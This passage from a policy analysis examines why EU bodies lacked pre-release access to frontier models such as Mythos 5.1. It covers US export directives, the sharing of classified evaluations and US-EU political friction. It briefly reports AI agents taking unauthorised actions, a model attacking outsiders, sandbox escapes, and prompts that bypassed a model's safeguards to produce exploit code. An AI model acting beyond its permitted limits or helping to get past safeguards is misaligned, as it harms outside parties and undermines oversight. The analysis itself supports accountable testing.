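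Even so, Anthropic had less freedom than OpenAI in May, because the White House had just objected to its expansion plan. OpenAI came under similar pressure only in late June, when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on one unnamed source, describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI agreed. Gold's unnamed source said that the company and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

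The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that Washington was concerned about what the models could do rather than which company made them. By June, the US government had ordered one developer to limit who could use its model and had asked another, with a comparable model, to do the same. A European official who saw only that access was limited could easily have mistaken Anthropic's caution for hostility towards Brussels.

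### Why did UK AISI lose access too?

A lack of secure arrangements or trust cannot easily explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The institute had already tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and had years of practice handling unreleased models. According to the Financial Times, as reported by The Next Web, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1.

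Another possibility, although no published report suggests it, is that Anthropic or American officials doubted UK AISI's ability to contain the model after it attacked outsiders in July. Any loss of confidence seems to have been limited. Järviniemi and colleagues later studied Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original test, so the institute evidently kept that model after the incident. OpenAI also let it test Astra only weeks after the institute reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions.

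Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to domestic and international partners. A company acting entirely on its own judgement would not need to coordinate with the government before admitting a British tester, though this does not prove that the government ordered the exclusion.

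Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked for an American review before UK AISI's tests. It relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It is unclear whether the request predates Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment.

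The senior official said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict that, unless American officials had reviewed Astra even earlier. In that case, the United States would review each model first, and a partner's delay would depend on how long the American review took. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, so officials may have wanted more time to review it.

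This kind of queue involves secrecy in the sense that access to a dangerous capability is restricted until American systems are secured. But that secrecy applied to Britain too, despite its secure buildings, vetted staff and decades of intelligence sharing. A European team with security clearance would have had no better claim to Mythos 5.1 than UK AISI did.

Britain's position has since recovered, at least officially. The day after the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither statement gave ENISA the same assurance. If American pressure also kept Mythos 5.1 from ENISA, the October reversal may have left that obstacle in place.

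### How well each explanation fits

| Case | Secrecy of the capability | Developer's choice | US government pressure | No secure EU arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: UK AISI in, AI Office out | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber: offered to the Commission | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Partly |
| Mythos 5: UK AISI in July, ENISA in September | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits |
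| GPT-6 Astra: ENISA within about a week | Does not fit | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| Mythos 5.1: withheld from both | Partly | Partly | Fits | Does not fit |

These scores are judgements. The April case is consistent with almost every explanation, so it does little to help us choose between them. The two September cases are more useful because they rule out more. The Astra case is hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps dangerous cyber capabilities from European civilian bodies. It is also hard to blame European unreadiness for what happened with Mythos 5.1.

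Nothing in the table clearly contradicts the developer's choice as an explanation, but this is partly because almost any decision by a company can count as its own choice, including a decision to go along with a request from the White House. The explanation has real support only in May, when OpenAI's offer to the Commission came nearly three weeks before Anthropic's, and even then the White House had recently objected to Anthropic's plans.

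The most likely explanation for the delay changes over the year. Before June, Anthropic's caution probably explains most of it, perhaps reinforced by the White House. Over the summer, the directive stopped access for 18 days, and talks about terms and security took up much of the rest of the season. By September, the best explanation for the delay with Mythos 5.1 is American control over the order in which bodies got access. Secrecy was a reason for caution throughout, but it does not explain why some bodies got access and others did not.

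### What disclosure would settle it

Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty about what happened in the spring by publishing its April list of about 70 organisations. If the list included ENISA or another EU body, the White House objection directly delayed European access. Otherwise, Anthropic had not yet chosen to include an EU body, and the White House bears less of the responsibility.

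The most useful documents about the summer would be the dated drafts of the access terms between Anthropic and the Commission. They would show whether ENISA was waiting for Anthropic, Anthropic was waiting for ENISA, or both were waiting for American approval. People can request them under the EU's law on public access to documents, although the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or public security. Even a one-line statement of which configuration ENISA received would help, because a long negotiation would be much easier to justify if that version had its safeguards off.

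The text and date of the White House request would help show why Anthropic refused European access to Mythos 5.1 in September. If the request was made before 1 September and covered all foreign testers, it almost certainly explains that refusal. If it came later or named only Britain, Anthropic would have more to explain about both refusals.

Later launches offer a further check on why European access was delayed. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google said on 30 September it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). A dated list of the government bodies that received each model would help,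 particularly for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had also developed and withheld Mythos 5.1, and by the time it released 5.2, the White House had reportedly dropped its request about Britain and ENISA already had working arrangements with the company. If UK AISI got Mythos 5.2 before launch and ENISA did not, neither Anthropic's general caution nor European unreadiness would convincingly explain the difference.

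## Does US national security law stop findings from crossing the Atlantic?

American control over who gets a model first best explains why Europe lacks access to Mythos 5.1, but that control could rest on law or merely on influence. A developer that defies an export order risks prosecution, but it can legally turn down a White House request. European officials need to know which kind of control they face so they can decide whether to seek a licence or a new rule, or to rely on persuasion.

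US law could restrict three things: access to a model, the US government's test results, and the documents a developer writes for regulators. The June directive, the strictest US measure of 2026, covered only access to models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government had already tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

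At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

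Exporters call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching certain customers in China.

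Lutnick claimed two legal bases, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

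In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else, that Fable 5 remained restricted, and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were cleared, including companies and government agencies.

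Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department can restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

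### Why lawyers called the directive novel

Most people use a frontier model over the internet and never hold a copy of it. Lutnick treated this remote use as an export.

The Commerce Department had long taken the opposite view of software in the cloud. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions that the department issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them, and they are still on the department's website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably thought the department lacked that power.

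Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". But the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown note that Lutnick never identified that item. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only a model's weights.

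The provision on military intelligence fits awkwardly too, because it concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that models this good at hacking gave the department a factual basis for its fears, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the law on emerging technologies requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His argument is stronger for the military intelligence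 provision than for the one on emerging technologies.

A court might have resolved these doubts. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on the directive, so the department can still claim the same powers.

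### Did any British or European tester keep access?

Nothing public shows that Washington exempted UK AISI or any EU body. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But she described the models as unavailable worldwide and did not say that the institute had kept them.

The British government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to a Telegraph report relayed in TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the EU lobbied as well.

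As far as anyone outside government can tell, the partial return on 26 June did not help either of them. The annex is not public, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes all the cleared organisations as American. Ticong's remark that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 during the restrictions may refer to the last days of June, but it could equally refer to the institute's July tests.

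From 30 June, no export control prevented European testers from accessing Mythos 5, but the Commission did not confirm ENISA's access for another 72 days. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add international partners. When The Next Web reported UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 in September, it did not mention a new export order.

For most of the summer, then, the American obstacle was weaker than a legal ban, though perhaps not by much. The executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to show the government their models before release, expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that voluntary route. The detailed terms of Anthropic's promises to Lutnick are also secret. A company in that position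 may well treat a government request as compulsory.

### Whose consent a test result needs

The directive restricted use of the models but did not restrict findings about them. On 30 June Anthropic published its own analysis of the Amazon technique. It reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

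Anyone in Brussels could read that, but it is limited evidence because the developer chose which of CAISI's conclusions to relay and did not describe the centre's methods or give its numbers. Even less is known about the assessment behind the directive. Kessler told the House committee that judging a model's risks was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. The four House members had asked for the technical evaluations and the names of the bodies that took part, which suggests that Congress had not seen them either.

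Some of that material may be classified. American officials can classify information that the government owns, produced or controls if they judge that its release would damage national security. A CAISI test could become classified because of its result or because of what went into it, such as an intelligence agency's description of how a foreign service breaks into networks.

The originator of classified information retains control over who receives it. If the National Security Agency supplied that description, CAISI would normally need the agency's consent before sending its report abroad. UK AISI, like any foreign recipient, would then need US consent before forwarding the report to the AI Office or using its contents in a British report for Brussels.

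This rule of originator consent is the clearest way American secrecy could keep a finding from the EU. A single classified American contribution can restrict a whole British report, so close cooperation between London and Washington can make British findings harder to share. When UK AISI runs a test on its own, the results belong to the British government even if the model is American, and US classification rules do not cover them. The institute's contract with the developer may still limit what it can pass on.

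The EU and the United States can already exchange classified information under the *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007), printed in the Official Journal of the European Union. Statewatch's *EU state & US government agreement on the exchange of classified information* (2007) lists the Commission among the signatories and notes that the agreement covers justice and home affairs as well as defence and foreign policy, and extends to private contractors. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could in principle receive a classified CAISI report if the officials reading it had the necessary clearances. The agreement does not name ENISA, which is a separate agency.

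The agreement governs how each side protects what it receives, but does not oblige either to send anything. It also lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other side supplied it. CAISI could therefore send a report on Heron to warn the AI Office of the danger, but refuse to let the Office use it in an enforcement case. Nuclear weapon designs are harder to share because American law allows their transfer only under a special kind of agreement, like the 1958 one with Britain, and the EU has none.

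The EU and Britain concluded a similar agreement in December 2020, alongside their trade deal. It also covers the Commission and lets each side decide what to share. It is more practical for the AI Office because it treats the British marking "Official-Sensitive" as equivalent to EU Restricted, which Commission staff can read without a clearance. If UK AISI gave its Heron report that marking, the AI Office's current safety unit could probably read it.

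There is no public evidence that either agreement has ever been used to share results from a model test. Much of CAISI's work would require neither, since its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. Unclassified results can still contain a company's secrets, and American officials commit a crime if they disclose those without legal authority. The developer can remove that obstacle by consenting.

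### What the Code lets a company black out

The AI Office can also learn about American tests from the developers. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the Office their Model Reports unredacted, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions.

The exception is narrow. A company may redact a passage only if a law requires it, not because the passage is embarrassing or the White House would prefer to keep it private. Ordinary trade secrets do not qualify either; the AI Office receives them in full and must protect them. But the law requiring redaction need not be European, and American secrecy law plainly applies to an American company.

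The Code is less strict about reports by outside evaluators, which a signatory must attach only as far as its existing confidentiality duties allow. If CAISI's agreement with a developer bars the developer from passing on CAISI's report, the developer can leave it out, even if nothing in it is classified. The full agreements are not public, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

The AI Act has no explicit exception for US secrecy law. If the AI Office formally requested a passage that US law forbade the company to disclose, the company would have to choose between a fine in Europe and prosecution in the United States. The Office would gain little by forcing that choice, because it could use its own powers to test the model.

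### Heron in a classified test

Suppose CAISI tests Heron in a classified environment with the model's safeguards off. Heron attacks a simulated network defended against the methods of a real foreign hacking group, and CAISI learned of those methods from an intelligence agency. Heron takes control of the network in eight of ten attempts. CAISI briefs a few of the developer's employees who hold clearances. The company strengthens its filters, then writes its Model Report for the AI Office.

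| Part of the Model Report | Whose information it is | Could it reach Brussels? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Heron and the company's own cyber tests | Developer's | Yes, in full |
| The fact that CAISI tested Heron | CAISI's and the developer's | Yes, unless that fact is itself classified |
| The eight successes in ten attempts | CAISI's | Only if CAISI declassifies the figure or releases it under the 2007 agreement |
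| The hacking group's methods | The intelligence agency's | Only with that agency's consent, which is unlikely |
| The stronger filters | Developer's | Yes, though perhaps without the full reason for the change |
| The judgement that Heron is safe enough to release | Developer's | Yes, but without all the evidence behind it |

Most of the report could be sent across the Atlantic. The missing parts show how Heron performs against realistic methods, so they would help the AI Office most if it doubted the company's judgement.

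The Office might not know that anything was missing. If the employees who write the Model Report have no security clearance, their colleagues cannot tell them what CAISI found. The report would then omit the finding without a redaction, which would have prompted the Office to ask about it.

The company could avoid much of this problem by running another test on a network based on publicly known methods. It would own the result and could send it to Brussels. This works only if the designers do not borrow from the classified test, and the new test may be easier or harder than the classified one.

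### What is law and what is choice

American law forbids less than the June directive might suggest. Officials may not release classified information without authority, and they have no legal way to give nuclear weapon designs to the EU. For 18 days, a developer could not let most foreigners use either of two models without a licence. Otherwise the law mostly leaves the decision to American officials, who choose what to classify, whom to license and what to release to an ally. An official who wanted the AI Office to know that Heron had passed a difficult cyber test could arrange it under the existing rules.

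One could fairly argue that discretion this wide works much like a prohibition. Officials risk prison for wrongly releasing a secret but almost nothing for holding back a useful finding, so they will often hold findings back even where the law permits sharing. A government can lower this barrier without changing any law by instructing its officials to share.

Published evaluations need no such instruction. Anyone can read the joint American and British reports of 2024, and UK AISI still publishes many of its findings. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research by the autumn of 2026, and nobody has said that secrecy law required it to. The AI Office may lose more from the end of CAISI's publications than from anything CAISI has classified.

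### Rules that would settle it

In a letter of 3 August, five US senators asked the administration to say which legal powers it would use to restrict models and how it would avoid cutting off users in allied countries (U.S. Senate, 2026). They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and governments towards Chinese models, and called for a framework in law. They were mainly concerned about customers, but a statute could also protect government testers.

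The most useful rule on access would be a standing exception in the export regulations for public testing bodies in allied countries, naming UK AISI, the AI Office and ENISA. The regulations already contain exceptions for cooperating governments. If the department issued another directive like June's, these bodies would keep their access unless it gave a reason to remove it. The exception would matter even more if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, because the department's power over remote use would then be much harder to challenge in court.

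An exception would let a company give access but would not require it to. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from most foreign partners after the controls ended, and it could do the same with a later model.

The 2007 agreement already provides the legal channel for sharing results, so CAISI and the AI Office would need only a working arrangement. CAISI could write a separate, releasable summary of each classified report, as intelligence agencies often do. For Heron, CAISI might write that the model, with its safeguards off, took control of a well-defended network in most attempts. This would give the AI Office a reason to run its own test without revealing anything about the hacking group.

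Findings about safeguards could be shared in a similar form. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would score how much extra capability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A regulator could judge from the scores how urgent the problem was without anyone having to disclose the technique.

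The arrangement would also have to specify how the AI Office may use a summary. If CAISI limited it to background use, the Office might not even be allowed to cite it when asking a developer for access.

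## Does political friction between Washington and Brussels block recognition?

American law leaves most decisions about sharing test results to American officials. Since January 2025 those officials have worked for an administration that attacks EU digital rules as trade barriers, so they might withhold findings from the AI Office, which enforces some of those rules. The AI Office and its American counterpart began working together before this dispute, so their history allows a partial test of whether it has affected sharing.

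### What the two offices did in 2024

In April 2024 American and European ministers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the sixth meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, through which they coordinate policy. At the meeting, the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, agreed to set up a dialogue to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, who co-chaired the meeting for the Commission, said the work would go beyond testing to cover methods and "how to understand and interpret regulatory approaches in both jurisdictions", the Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported.

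The two offices first met on 11 July 2024 in Washington. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three topics: marking AI-generated content so people can recognise it, governments' own computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, which in practice meant weather modelling. The guests included American and European forecasters. Afterwards the offices said they were interested in exploring watermarking tools and wanted to build an international network of institutes. NIST mentioned no joint model tests or plans to exchange results.

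Britain got much further in the same year. It signed its memorandum with the United States in the week of the Leuven meeting, and by November the two countries' institutes had published findings on an unreleased Anthropic model. Friction cannot explain the difference, because relations between Washington and Brussels were good at the time. A better explanation is that the AI Office had little to bring to a joint test, since it was less than six months old at the time of the Washington meeting and would not gain its enforcement powers for another two years.

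There is no public record of a second meeting or of a decision to end the dialogue, which seems to have lapsed after the change of administration. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reports that the EU and the US were negotiating a new dialogue on digital rules by April 2026, which suggests that the old forum no longer served that purpose. Politics may therefore have ended a relationship that could have led to sharing test results, but it did not interrupt any publicly known sharing.

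### A quarrel mostly about other laws

During the 2025 trade negotiations, the United States pressed hard for changes to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) reported that the final text left out these demands. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (21 August 2025), the two sides promised only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act or the evaluation of AI models.

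Even during a trade dispute, the US and the EU committed to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement in a neighbouring field, cybersecurity, so that they could accept more of each other's security tests. The EU also reaffirmed that, under a 1998 agreement, American testing bodies can assess radio equipment for the European market, including its cybersecurity.

They then did little about it. In May 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the technology industry, wrote of an "urgent need to start working" on the agreement. A month later, its paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposed that each side start by accepting the other's test results for a few clearly defined product categories. That first step would build on the rules for radio equipment and would not cover frontier models.

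DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the governments to restart their Cyber Dialogue with "institutional firebreaks", so that technical work could continue during political disputes over digital policy. Its members evidently worry that one dispute can hold up unrelated work. But low priority may explain the delay just as well. On 20 May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed on the tariff cuts promised in the same trade statement, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026). Tariffs cost exporters money every day, while the lack of an agreement on security tests is easier to tolerate.

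In December 2025, the State Department barred five people from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act and had attended the Leuven meeting. The other four came from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. An AI Office official preparing a case against an American developer might reasonably worry about a similar ban. But the dispute was about online speech, and no similar measure against the Office's staff has come to light.

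The EU has loosened parts of the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). American pressure may have contributed, though companies had also lobbied for a delay. The changes delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the AI Office's powers over frontier models, so if Washington hoped to stop the Office from examining American models, it did not succeed.

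Friction may have had more effect on the Commission's plans for future rules. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides if other countries did not follow (summarised by Uuk). The AI Office can already demand everything it would need to check an American test result.

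### New talks, on American terms

The dialogue under negotiation in April would give the US government a part in how the EU applied its rules, although Brussels called the rules themselves non-negotiable, Table.Media reported. In June the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for involving Washington in a dialogue about EU proceedings against American technology companies, according to *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026).

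Such a dialogue could do more harm than good to the exchange of test results. If American officials used it to defend OpenAI or Anthropic, the AI Office would have reason to tell them as little as possible about its evidence. It would have the same reason to be guarded with CAISI, which has instructions to resist foreign regulation.

The June directive made European leaders more eager to reach an understanding with Washington. Five days after it took effect, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, that the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI". She said it was in both sides' interest that people and companies could safely use the best models (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

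Washington was also proposing a partnership. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系* (李丹, 2026) relays American press reports of a one-page draft declaration with three aims: regulation that favours innovation, joint research on AI technology and its export, and two-way investment. Testing models was not among them. Some member states feared that the United States would use the partnership to promote its own AI products. On the day of the report, the Commission nevertheless confirmed that the EU had joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains.

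By November the mood had cooled again, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described European reluctance to go along with a larger American plan. The administration wants to cooperate with the EU on AI, but mainly on chips, exports and investment, where the AI Office has little to offer.

### The network of institutes

The United States and the EU still meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include Britain. The US institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

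The AI Office has done technical work in the International Network. In July 2025 the network published its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). Von der Leyen and Trump reached their trade deal the same month. European officials were testing how well agents could hack as part of a network that the United States had founded and still belonged to, whatever the state of political relations between Washington and Brussels.

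CAISI has stayed in the network for openly national reasons. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it said it wanted to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, and would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". It also hosted the San Diego meeting. It noted with satisfaction that the members' early consensus on automated tests reflected much of its own work, so an administration that wants other countries to adopt American testing methods has good reason to keep talking to them.

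In the summer of 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, how to bring out a model's full ability, what to record and how to make two evaluations comparable. Recognition requires this kind of guidance. If UK AISI and CAISI both tested Heron and got different success rates, the AI Office would need to know whether both teams used the same model settings and counted successes in the same way.

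Canada's institute also published a paper for the network on what evaluators should share. It recommends that they disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details. An official in Brussels could learn a good deal from a report written that way.

So far, though, the members have announced shared methods and joint exercises, and none has announced passing its findings on an unreleased model to another member through the network. American officials can support common methods with almost no political risk, but giving a regulator evidence about an American product is a much bigger step.

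Financial regulators show that regular contact can survive a trade dispute. On 9 and 10 June 2026, officials from the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury met the Commission and the European Central Bank in Brussels to exchange views on regulation, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic received the June directive. The comparison has limits because both sides regulate banks, whereas the AI Office's closest American counterpart does not regulate anyone.

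### The Finnish–Norwegian proposal

European leaders have also tried to bypass the dispute between Washington and Brussels. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which was signed by von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 18 other countries. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

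The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported. Britain and France were also missing from the list published that day, although both belong to the network and run their own institutes, so a missing signature is a poor measure of a government's interest in testing. Still, an institution without the United States would struggle to verify much, because most frontier developers are American.

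The proposal for shared incident reports looks more achievable because it doesn't require a new institution. If such a system had existed in July, the AI Office might not have had to spend months asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred.

The Commission has kept pressing for a global agreement. Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposed international regulation, but said talks were under way in the G7. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would be more open to a pact, according to Uuk. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time.

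### What Washington wanted in the autumn

The administration set out its programme most clearly in early September, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the "Carolina Principles" at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles oppose new regulators and laws written for a single technology (Pixel Magazine's *Chefe tech da UE diz que os EUA vão ter regras* (2026)). Both the AI Office and the AI Act fit that description.

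Virkkunen played down the gap between European and American tech rules, arguing that American courts police technology companies anyway (AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026)). Lawsuits do put pressure on companies, but they usually follow an injury and don't produce test results that Brussels could use before a model's release.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would check that they kept their promises, according to ABC News. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, joined the accord. In early December Reuters reported that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January.

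Trump's statements in November fit the same pattern. Early in the month, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means promises that companies make to the White House and "regulation" means rules like the EU's. A technical exchange between CAISI and the AI Office would fall somewhere between such promises and rules, and nothing Trump said rules it out.

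### CAISI without a director

A European official trying to arrange such an exchange in late 2026 would have struggled to find the right American to ask. In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

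At the same time, the White House was becoming more involved in running the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it with him. The three senior officials who were to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that by November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

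Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others quoted in the article think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Who the new managers are matters more to Brussels than the reporting line. Kratsios argues publicly against regulators like the AI Office, and Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request that held up UK AISI's access. Either man could approve an exchange with the AI Office, but neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

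### Who is actually holding back?

The argument that political friction blocks recognition relies on the lapsed dialogue, the public hostility and CAISI's new management. It would be stronger if American officials had treated the EU clearly worse than other outsiders.

Political friction between Washington and Brussels has mostly not blocked recognition. When CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, everyone lost access, and by August Congress was asking why. In its request about new models, the White House named Britain, which has no AI Act and whose institute cannot fine anyone. If anger at European regulation had been the main motive, Britain should have been the least likely target. Washington's wish to see American models first explains the request better.

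The one sign of different treatment is that Britain received an assurance in October that its early access would continue, while ENISA did not publicly receive one. That may be because Britain had more to lose and lobbied harder. But if CAISI starts publishing again, or sends its findings to London and refuses the same summary to Brussels, friction will become a much better explanation than it is now.

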